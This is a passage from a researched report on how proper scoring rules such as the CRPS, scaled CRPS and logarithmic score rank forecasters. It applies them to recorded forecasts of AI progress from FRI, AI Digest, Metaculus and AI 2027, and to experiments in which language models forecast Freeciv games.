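When Bosse and colleagues applied the transformation to models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the rankings changed regardless of which dates, locations and targets they looked at. The transformed scores penalised models more for missing the start of a rise in cases and less for missing a decline after a peak. Neither ranking is wrong, but an evaluator who chooses the scale after seeing the outcomes can influence which model ranks first. Anyone scoring forecasts of a milestone date faces the same choice between measuring the waiting time in years and taking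 its logarithm.

### Averages and the scaled CRPS

The scale also affects how much each question counts in an average. If a forecaster reports the true normal distribution, the expected CRPS is its standard deviation divided by √π, so questions with large uncertainty contribute most. Bolin and Wallin (2019) show in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* that this can lead to unintuitive rankings.

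In one example, two questions have true standard deviations of 2 and 20. One forecaster gives standard deviations of 4 and 20, and a second gives 2 and 30. The second forecaster made the smaller relative mistake, but loses 0.56 in expected CRPS, compared with the first forecaster's 0.18. Under the logarithmic score, the second forecaster loses 0.13 and the first loses 0.32.

Bolin and Wallin call a rule *locally scale invariant* if the expected loss from a small misreport, relative to the uncertainty of the question, does not depend on how large that uncertainty is. The logarithmic score has this property and the CRPS does not. They therefore propose the *scaled CRPS*:

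SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

As in the CRPS, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the distance to the outcome relative to the forecast's spread. That term alone would reward very wide forecasts, so the second term penalises spread.

The scaled CRPS is proper because the CRPS is. Write D(F) and D(G) for the average distance between two draws from the report and from the truth. The propriety of the CRPS means that the average distance between a draw from F and a draw from G is at least half of D(F) + D(G). The expected scaled CRPS is therefore at least

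½ + ½ [D(G)/D(F) + ln D(F)].

The expression in brackets is smallest when D(F) = D(G). The total is then 1 + ½ ln D(G), which is the score an honest forecaster expects.

For the Cybench forecasts, A had the better ordinary CRPS, but B has the better scaled CRPS (2.76 to A's 3.00) because A's distance from the outcome was large relative to its narrow spread.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues find the scaled CRPS harder to interpret than the ordinary one, and point out that it does not measure relative error. In *Choosing the right forecast*, King (2023) summarises Bolin and Wallin's paper and explains that the logarithmic score and the scaled CRPS are often not *robust*, meaning that a few extreme observations can greatly change the average. Bolin and Wallin found a robust version of the scaled CRPS, but it is no longer strictly scale invariant. They conjecture that there may be no rule with both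 properties.

The CRPS and the scaled CRPS may well agree in practice. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models with the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF for temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the average CRPS of the AI models was 17% and 25% lower, and the improvements under the scaled CRPS were similar. But the AI models had the better CRPS over most land areas, so the weight given to each place mattered little. Agreement is less certain when forecasters have different strengths, as is likely when questions cover both AI revenue and benchmarks.

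### Extreme outcomes

Some readers may care mainly about very fast AI progress. An evaluator can focus on this with the *weighted CRPS*,

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where the weight w(x) is never negative and does not depend on the outcome. In the *threshold-weighted* version that Wessel and colleagues use, w(x) is 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. This amounts to treating all values below the threshold as equal to it, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS. The score stays proper, just as it does with a fixed horizon for dates.

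With a threshold of 75%, A scores 6.28 and B scores 5.09 on the Cybench forecasts. B ranks first because A's advantage in the ordinary CRPS came entirely from thresholds below 75%.

Scoring only the questions where something extreme happened rewards people who always predict extremes. Suppose there are 100 possible breakthroughs, each with a 10% chance of happening within a year, and ten of them happen. An honest forecaster gave each one 10%, and an alarmist gave each one 90%.

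| Average Brier score | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ten breakthroughs that happened | 0.81 | **0.01** |
| All 100 questions | **0.09** | 0.73 |

The *forecaster's dilemma* arises when people judge forecasters only after a surprise, which makes honest forecasters look bad and those who exaggerate look good. The Brier score is proper, but it loses this property when people select questions by their outcomes. Evaluating forecasts only on the AI milestones that arrived surprisingly early creates the same problem.

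Wessel and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their thresholds in advance from temperatures in 1979–2017 and scoring every forecast, whether or not the temperature exceeded the threshold. They also show how scoring only the occasions with record heat can mislead. ECMWF issues a single high-resolution forecast as well as a large set of simulations. On more than 80% of occasions with record heat, the single forecast was above the average of the simulations, so it had a much smaller error. But an average is always less extreme than many of the individual simulations, so this does not show that the single forecast was better overall.

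Even a weighted CRPS can barely penalize errors in forecasting the most extreme outcomes. Taillardat and colleagues prove that, for any true distribution, a forecast can have a completely different kind of tail and still have an expected weighted CRPS arbitrarily close to the best possible value. This can happen because the forecast can almost match the true distribution except at values so improbable that they hardly affect the average score. Taillardat and colleagues cite a more general result by Brehmer and Strokorb that extends the problem to other proper scores.

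Taillardat and colleagues simulated a million rounds, drawing outcomes from exponential distributions with a scale that varied from round to round. An "extremist" forecaster knew the scale in each round but exaggerated it by 80%, which leaves the type of tail correct. The climatological forecaster used the long-run distribution, which has a much heavier tail. The extremist's average CRPS was 22.9% above the ideal forecaster's, and the climatological forecaster's was only 14.3% above it. Taillardat and colleagues consider this a fault, because they think a forecast with the right type of tail should rank first when extremes matter. They suggest studying the whole distribution of CRPS values instead of the average. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) presents a variant of the scaled approach for such forecasts. However, a set of a few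 dozen AI questions may have no extreme outcomes to study.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an evaluator has chosen a rule and subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on every question. If the differences have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for the true mean extends about 1.96 × s/√n on either side of m, where n is the number of independent questions. The interval excludes zero if

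n > (1.96 × s/m)².

With a mean difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, this requires about 384 questions. In the logarithmic score, a mean difference of 0.1 means that one forecaster typically gave the outcome about 10% more probability than the other. With a dozen questions, the interval would extend 0.57 on either side, so a difference of 0.1 would be almost no evidence that one forecaster is better. Even 384 questions are enough only if the observed difference is at least as large as the true one. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 requires about 785 questions.

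Large faults can be detected with far fewer questions. If outcomes followed A's distribution and a forecaster reported B's, the average difference in score between the two distributions would reach 1.96 standard errors after about 7 questions with the logarithmic score and 8 with the CRPS. If outcomes followed B's distribution and the forecaster reported A's, it would take about 20 questions with the logarithmic score and 33 with the CRPS. The logarithmic score needs fewer questions in the second case because it heavily penalises A's narrow distribution when outcomes fall in its tails.

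In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) simulated 19 kinds of error in forecasts of many quantities at once. They adjusted the size of each error so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time with 30 outcomes, then measured how often other proper scores would detect it, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The CRPS, averaged over the quantities, did nearly as well when the mean of one quantity was wrong, detecting the error about 75% of the time. But its detection rate was only 40% when the standard deviation of one quantity was too small, and less than 10% when correlations between quantities were missing. The last result is unsurprising, since the CRPS scored each quantity separately. The comparison takes the logarithmic score as its standard, so it can't show how often that score does worse.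 Still, it suggests that a tie in CRPS over 30 questions is weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good.

Comparisons are fairer if both forecasters answer the same questions. Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 expert forecasts from 49 studies. In one study, 20 experts estimated 16 quantities related to ice sheets, and Nane and Cooke recorded where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between the questions explained 55% of the variance in these positions, while differences between the experts explained less than 2%. An expert who got easier questions could look much better than an equally skilled colleague.

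The formula for n also assumes that the questions are independent, which questions about AI milestones probably are not. A forecaster who expects faster progress than a rival may win or lose on many of them together. If the score differences on every pair of questions have a correlation of 0.05, then 384 questions provide about as much information as 19 independent ones, and adding more such questions can never raise that number above 20.

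Weather forecasters have a similar problem, since a heatwave lasts several days. Wessel and colleagues used a *Diebold–Mariano test*, which checks whether the average score difference is zero and allows for correlation between nearby days. For their intervals, they repeatedly drew blocks of five consecutive days from the data, which keeps most of the dependence within each block. An evaluator of AI forecasts could draw whole years, or groups of questions that depend on the same models. But a survey that covers only one year has only one yearly block, so this method cannot show how the ranking might have differed in another year.

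## Records of AI forecasts scored after the event

Several organisations have compared forecasts about AI with the outcomes. Their records cover few questions, and some of the best-known figures in them do not come from proper scoring rules.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons or *superforecasters*, people with excellent results in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, and finally forecast again in mixed groups. FRI promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. It also gave participants an incentive to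 write explanations that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about the best AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

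The table adds the logarithmic score of each probability.

| Question | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' logarithmic score | Superforecasters' logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 2.45 | 3.77 |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | **1.55** | **2.60** |

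FRI's headline figures, 24.6% and 9.7%, are averages of the linear score, which is not a proper scoring rule. The experts would still rank first under any score that improves with the probability given to the outcome, because they gave it a higher probability than the superforecasters did on all four questions. The difference of 1.04 in the average logarithmic score means that the experts' probabilities for the outcomes were typically about 2.8 times as high.

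However, a MATH result is a number on a scale, so a probability for "the outcome" has to refer to some range of results, and FRI's post does not specify which. If FRI fixed the ranges in advance, its scores are ordinary logarithmic scores of binned forecasts, which are proper. But the figures could also be the probability of a result at least as high as the actual one. Someone who was certain that AI would score 100% on MATH would then get a perfect score whatever happened. Similarly, if the Olympiad figure is the probability of a gold medal by 2025, someone who had confidently expected one in 2023 would score better than someone who was unsure between 2025 and 2026. Such a measure would reward optimism about AI rather than accuracy, even after taking logarithms.

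The table also compares two group forecasts, so it can't show how well a typical expert or superforecaster did. For example, if two people gave an outcome probabilities of 1% and 41.8%, their average probability of 21.4% has a logarithmic score of 1.54, but their individual scores average 2.74. If FRI's figures are group medians, they provide even less information about individuals, because a few participants who gave the outcome almost no probability could greatly worsen the average logarithmic score without moving the median.

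### Near-equal accuracy on all 38 questions

On the full set of resolved questions, FRI found almost no difference between superforecasters and experts who answered within their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the median to the 57th percentile of a bell curve, and the differences were not statistically significant. By comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

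FRI's post gives these results without the formula for the accuracy scores. Scores expressed in standard deviations show how participants compare with each other, not how close their forecasts were to the truth. Dividing the scores on each question by their spread among participants may also make a proper score improper, because the spread depends on the outcome.

Superforecasters must have made up for their worse results on the four AI questions by doing better on others. They did better on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts more so. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million.

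Under the logarithmic score, the experts' total lead on the four AI questions is 4.17. The superforecasters would cancel this lead by scoring 0.12 better than the experts on each of the other 34 questions, which means giving each outcome about 1.13 times the probability the experts gave it. A near tie over all 38 questions is therefore compatible with a large difference on AI. But the four AI questions are weak evidence that the experts would win again, because they all depended on the same rapid progress in language models. The resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress, which the average of 24.6% leaves out.

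Individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. People who expect little to change tend to score well on such questions, but they scored poorly on those about AI benchmarks.

In FRI's data, the median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. Averaging the forecasts' density curves guarantees part of such an improvement under the logarithmic score and the CRPS, because the averaged distribution can never score worse than the average of the individual scores. If we average A's and B's density curves for the Cybench question, the combined forecast has a logarithmic score of 4.93, compared with an average of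 4.96 for their separate forecasts, and a CRPS of 14.88, compared with an average of 15.34. Under the linear score, averaging brings no such benefit, because the averaged forecast gets exactly the average score. Taking the median does not guarantee an improvement either.

FRI also tested whether accuracy on the resolved questions correlated with views about existential risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Forecasting skill may still be relevant to judging long-term risks, because accuracy over 38 questions may be too noisy a measure of skill to reveal anything but a strong relationship. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

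An earlier record than the tournament also shows forecasters underestimating AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023, and progress on MATH and other benchmarks fell in "the far right tail" of the distributions that both AI experts and superforecasters had given. These outcomes had probability integral transform values close to 1, which indicates that the forecasts were too low.

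### AI Digest's survey for 2025

A larger group of forecasters did better at forecasting benchmark results. AI Digest recruited 421 respondents for its 2025 survey, mostly through X and its newsletter. They were unusually confident about AI progress, with half expecting High Level Machine Intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes and counted how many of their 80% intervals contained the outcome.

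| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
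| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, where many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because they might attract scrutiny. The largest relative underestimate was for revenue. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI thinks this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold from the corrected starting value of about $6.4 billion.

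The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating in four areas. OpenAI removed one of these, persuasion, from its framework, so only three questions had an answer. The median probability of an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The following table compares these median forecasts with a constant forecast of 50%.

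| Average over the three questions | Median forecast | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score (higher is better) | **0.517** | 0.500 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.258 | **0.250** |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.715 | **0.693** |

The median forecast scores better than a coin flip under the linear score but worse under both proper scores, because they penalise the 30% forecast more heavily. Three questions are far too few to tell whether the respondents were worse than chance, but the example shows that the problem with linear scores can affect real forecasts.

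### Many intervals but few outcomes

Across all the questions, 77.5% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected under perfect calibration. This is weak evidence of calibration because the survey had only seven numerical outcomes. Everyone who answered a question was scored against the same outcome, so coverage on that question is the share of respondents whose interval contained it, not how often a forecaster's intervals are right.

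Suppose all respondents knew the true distribution for every question and gave the correct central 80% interval. Their intervals would be identical, so their coverage on any one question would be either 100% or 0%. Average coverage over seven independent questions would have a standard error of 15 percentage points. With 906 independent outcomes, the standard error would be only 1.3 points, so treating the intervals as independent makes the result look more than ten times as precise as it is.

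Overconfident people can have good coverage on a single question if the outcome happens to fall where their narrow intervals overlap. A single year of extraordinary growth can produce low coverage, so the 57.7% for revenue does not show that respondents' revenue intervals are generally too narrow.

An evaluator needs many forecasts from each respondent to measure that person's calibration, but here each respondent could give at most seven intervals, too few for a precise estimate. The intervals were also optional, and only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid one. Those who did may have thought more carefully about their uncertainty than the others.

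AI Digest also published a leaderboard. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project chose its scoring method and helped judge the outcomes, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous. Neither AI Futures Project's nor Epoch AI's account of the results explains the method. Scores ranged from about −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected High Level Machine Intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Averages so close to zero suggest that the method compared respondents with each other or with a fixed reference forecast. The long negative tail would fit a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalises confident misses, but other rules could produce it too. A rule for full distributions would also have to assume a spread for respondents who gave a best guess without an interval, and that assumption would affect their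 scores.

The leaderboard mixed people with different information because OpenAI announced its model o3 during the survey. The model raised the best known scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project was 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. People who answered later had a large advantage on some questions, but they could also overreact. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the final result among those who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered after.

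### How Metaculus scores its forecasters

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that all of the site's current scores are derived from the logarithmic score and that higher values are better. It says Metaculus rejects the linear score because that score isn't proper, but this argument does not rule out the CRPS, which is proper.

Logarithmic scores for yes/no questions are always negative on this scale, and Metaculus says that users found this unintuitive. It therefore shows two scores that can be positive. The *Baseline score* compares a forecast with one that gives the same probability to every outcome. For a yes/no question it is

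100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer would score 100. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it does not.

For a quantity, the reference is a flat density over the question's range. Metaculus's published limits imply that the score is 50 times the natural logarithm of the forecast's density divided by the flat density. On a Cybench question with a range from 0 to 100, the result of 82% would have given A about −31 and B about −5, so both would have scored below a flat forecast, which gets 0. The CRPS, where lower is better, instead ranks the flat forecast last, with 18.57 against A's 14.53 and B's 16.15. The flat forecast comes first on the logarithmic score because it gave the actual result slightly more density than B did, while the CRPS penalises it for all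 the probability it gave to very low scores.

The *Peer score* is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100 (or, as the published limits imply, by 50 for questions about quantities). If A and B were the only participants, B would get about +26 and A −26. The Peer scores on a question always add up to 0. Scoring forecasters relative to each other makes it easier to compare people who chose different questions, since a hard question lowers everybody's logarithmic score. But a positive Peer score only means that someone did better on average than the other participants, who may all have been badly wrong.

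Metaculus prevents infinite penalties by adding a flat density of 0.01 to every forecast of a quantity, on a scale where the whole range has length 1. The worst possible Baseline score for a quantity is then −230. Forecasters could gain very slightly if they offset this addition by submitting a slightly sharper curve than they believe. For yes/no questions, Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

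Questions about milestones often resolve early, and this can also distort the incentives. Metaculus averages a forecaster's scores over the life of a question. Suppose a question asks whether an AI system will pass some test within two years, and a forecaster sees a 30% chance that this will happen at the end of the first year and no chance of it happening later. If the average covered only the time until the question resolved, the first year's forecast would have full weight after a "yes" but only half weight after a "no". The forecaster's best report for the first year would then be

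0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 46%.

Metaculus avoids this by also counting the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date, scored as 0. The first year then has half the weight in both cases, and the best report is 30%. But people can get a surprisingly small score for being right about an early event.

Tournament prizes can also encourage forecasters to take risks. Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each participant's Peer scores over a tournament and divided the prize money in proportion to the squares of the positive totals. A certain total of 10 has a square of 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 has the same expected total but an expected square of 200, so taking risks can raise a forecaster's expected prize. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for a large number of independent questions, because luck then has little effect on the totals. A tournament about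 AI may not have enough independent questions for this, though Metaculus typically gives less weight to questions it considers highly correlated.

### Metaculus's early record on AI

Metaculus used the Brier score and the CRPS in an early analysis of its own record on AI. The analysis compared two ways of combining forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and the Metaculus Prediction also took forecasters' past performance into account.

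| Type of question | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (Brier score) | **0.182** | 0.207 |
| Quantity or date (CRPS) | 0.103 | **0.096** |

Neither way of combining forecasts was better on both types of question. The differences are small enough that a few questions might have reversed them. The two rows cover different questions, so these results do not show that the Brier score and the CRPS disagree.

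Metaculus published the analysis partly to answer a claim that its yes/no forecasts about AI were "near chance". It replied that a Brier score of 0.207 is hardly the same as a coin flip, which would score 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who always said either 29% or 71% would expect to score about 0.207, so the score could reflect useful knowledge. But a coin flip is easy to beat if most of the events did not happen. If 29% of them happened, someone who knew only this rate and gave it every time would also score about 0.207. The fair comparison is with the rate at which such events usually happen, as in Brier's example of the ten rain forecasts.

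The CRPS also needs a reference, such as a flat forecast. If the scores measure distance as a share of each question's range, a flat forecast would score 0.083 for an outcome in the middle of the range and 0.333 for one at either end. It would average 0.167 if outcomes were equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Both sets of predictions would beat this average, but the flat forecast could beat them if most outcomes fell near the middle.

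### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

Another approach is to compare the actual pace of progress with the forecast pace. *AI 2027* is a scenario from 2025 in which companies automate AI research, causing a surge in AI capabilities. In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, and it updated the grades in July. The grades express the actual pace as a percentage of the predicted pace. For example, if a benchmark score rises by 20 points in a year and the forecast was 40, the pace is 50%.

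This percentage is easy to understand and suggests how much one might have to stretch the rest of the timeline. But it depends on the starting value and the scale, as we can see by applying it to the medians from AI Digest's survey.

| Forecast | Starting value | Pace in absolute terms | Pace in growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (before o3) | 78% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% (after o3) | 56% | – |
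| AI revenue | $4.7 billion (used in the survey) | 227% | 152% |
| AI revenue | $6.4 billion (corrected) | 250% | 170% |

The growth-rate column compares the logarithms of the actual and predicted growth. The same revenue forecast can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5, depending on these choices.

Errors in the starting value also affected the grading of *AI 2027*. A reader who commented on the grading was surprised at how badly its prediction about *uplift*, the amount by which AI tools speed up people's work, had done, and mentioned that AI Futures Project had initially overestimated uplift. For example, forecasters might think AI speeds up research by 15% and expect this to double to 30% within a year, while the true speed-up rises from 5% to 15%. Measured from the mistaken starting value, there would be no progress, even though the true speed-up rose by 10 points, which is 67% of the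 predicted 15-point rise.

A pace percentage also doesn't reflect a forecast's uncertainty. On the Cybench question, progress was 174% of the pace implied by A's mean and 224% of the pace implied by B's. These figures would be the same if A and B had claimed to be certain of those means. Averaging pace percentages can also mislead, since one prediction at 50% and another at 150% average to 100%, the same as two exact predictions.

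It also matters whether a scenario represents the forecaster's mode or median. Readers of the grading discussed a chart that showed Daniel Kokotajlo's *mode*, the single most likely course, separately from Eli Lifland's median. When a distribution of dates has a long tail of later years, the mode comes before the median. For example, if the waiting time for a milestone has a lognormal distribution with a median of four years and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the mode is about 3.1 years, and the milestone has a 69% chance of arriving later than that. A calibrated forecaster should therefore usually expect progress to be slower than the most likely course, and slower progress would not by itself show that the forecaster was too optimistic.

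AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, and the new ones have yet to be scored. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, after improvements to the model and the evidence. The original version of the model used the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

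### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) could eventually provide a better record. FRI announced in November 2025 that the panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the experts' beliefs about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The paper has an appendix on combining the members' distributions, so an evaluator could score each group's whole forecast.

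In the survey for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, FRI asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the longest *80% time horizon* of any AI system at the end of 2026. This measure, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with 80% reliability. The three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours, which is double the starting value of 1.5 hours or slightly more.

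Point errors are unlikely to show much about which group forecast best. If the outcome is 6 hours, a median of 3 hours will be one doubling too low and a median of 3.5 hours 0.78 doublings too low. A proper score of the full distributions could separate the groups more clearly if one gave much more probability to rapid growth than the others. The evaluator should decide before the outcome is known whether to measure the CRPS in hours or in doublings.

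Some forecasts of this kind already appear too low. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which reports an earlier LEAP survey, says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, describes the employee's own forecasts of AI software skills for the end of 2026 as "much too conservative" only a month after they were made. When those forecasts were made, the best measured horizon at 50% reliability was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. These figures are not comparable with LEAP's, which require 80% reliability, because a system's horizon is shorter at higher reliability. LEAP's question covers the period up to 31 December 2026, so nobody can give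 it a final score yet.

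## Experiments that score the same forecasts in two ways

Researchers at FRI avoided the long wait for outcomes by having language models forecast events in computer games. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The games supply enough questions to score the same models under two rules. In one experiment, the more capable models did better under the Brier score and worse under the CRPS.

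### Forecasting a simulated world

Lee and colleagues stop each game at turn 60 and describe it in a report of about 300 lines, which includes the history of each civilization's cities, technologies and treasury. A model reads the report and answers questions about the game at intervals of 30 turns, from turn 90 to turn 270. The outcomes come from continuing the game, so they can't have been in any model's training data.

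The benchmark has 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, all from 11 games. Many come in pairs. For example, one question is whether a civilization called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and its partner is how many cities they will have. Lee and colleagues score the yes/no answers with the Brier score. For quantities, they calculate a CRPS from the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles that each model gives.

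The CRPS is divided by a fixed range (40 cities, 60 technologies or 2,000 pieces of gold) so that scores for questions with different units can be averaged. Dividing by a constant keeps the score proper.

Simulation also lets researchers play new games whenever they need more questions, or copy a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. For future work, Lee and colleagues propose restarting the same game many times with different random numbers, which would approximate the true distribution of outcomes. Each question currently has only one outcome.

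The two scores ranked the models differently. Among nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely, GPT-5.1 had the best average Brier score and o3 had the best CRPS. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst Brier score and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst CRPS.

The nine models' average CRPS rose from 0.134 of the range at turn 90 to 0.639 at turn 270. A flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the range, would score no worse than 0.333 for any outcome inside it. So at turn 270, either some outcomes fell far outside the ranges or flat forecasts would have scored better than the models' own.

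### Opposite results for more capable models

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested whether more capable models make better forecasts. They compared 29 models from seven companies, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each set of questions, they calculated the *rank correlation* between capability and accuracy, which is +1 if the more capable of any two models always has the better average score and −1 if the more capable model always has the worse one.

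| Freeciv forecasts | Score | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Brier | 27 | +0.45 |
| Quantities at turn 90 | CRPS | 28 | +0.67 |
| Quantities at turn 270 | CRPS | 28 | −0.42 |
| Quantities that often decline, turned into yes/no forecasts | Brier | 28 | +0.50 |
| The same quantities, scored as distributions | CRPS | 28 | −0.51 |

The yes/no questions and the questions about quantities are separate items, so the last two rows compare the two scores on the same forecasts. Merrill and colleagues took the quantile forecasts for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, and set a threshold at the median outcome for each quantity and turn. They then read each model's probability of exceeding the threshold from its quantiles. The same forecasts gave opposite signs under the two scores, so the difference in sign can't be explained by the models being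 better at one question format.

The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02. Merrill and colleagues calculated it by resampling the models while keeping the questions fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of games. Some of the models are also closely related. Keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthened the correlation to −0.68.

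They found the same pattern in several other datasets. In the tests below, the models saw only a series of past numbers, without being told what the numbers represented.

| Data | Forecast horizon | Rank correlation under the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated epidemics | 30 to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a sudden drop | up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
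| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1,339 seasons in individual states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| The same measles seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza, 50 series | pooled | +0.14 |

Merrill and colleagues conclude that more capable models do worse when a quantity grows faster than linearly and the growth may then break. The models detect the growth and extend it too far. The effect did not appear in linear series that dropped, so a drop alone did not produce it. It also did not appear in influenza, where even the most explosive epidemics overshot much less than the worst measles outbreaks.

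### Why one threshold can miss a bad forecast

Suppose a civilization's treasury turns out to hold 600 pieces of gold. A cautious forecaster had given a 50% chance to 400 and 50% to 700. A bold forecaster, who thought growth might continue, had given 30% to 400, 40% to 700 and 30% to 5,000.

One yes/no question is whether the treasury will exceed 500, and it does. The cautious forecaster gave this a 50% probability and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The bold forecaster gave it 70% and gets a better score of 0.09. The bold forecaster's score would be the same if the top 30% of the probability had been at 800 or at 5 million, because the Brier score depends only on the total probability above 500.

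The CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every threshold.

| Thresholds | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 400 to 600 | 50 | 18 |
| 600 to 700 | 25 | 49 |
| 700 to 5,000 | 0 | 387 |
| **CRPS** | **75** | **454** |

The bold forecaster does better at thresholds between 400 and 600 pieces of gold but has a CRPS six times as high, because the CRPS adds up the Brier score across all thresholds. The bold forecaster's Brier score is only 0.09 at each threshold between 700 and 5,000, but it adds up over a range of 4,300 pieces of gold.

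Both rules are proper, but they suit different purposes. Someone who only needs to know whether the civilization can afford something that costs 500 should prefer the bold forecast, while the CRPS may matter more to someone who has to plan for every possible size of the treasury.

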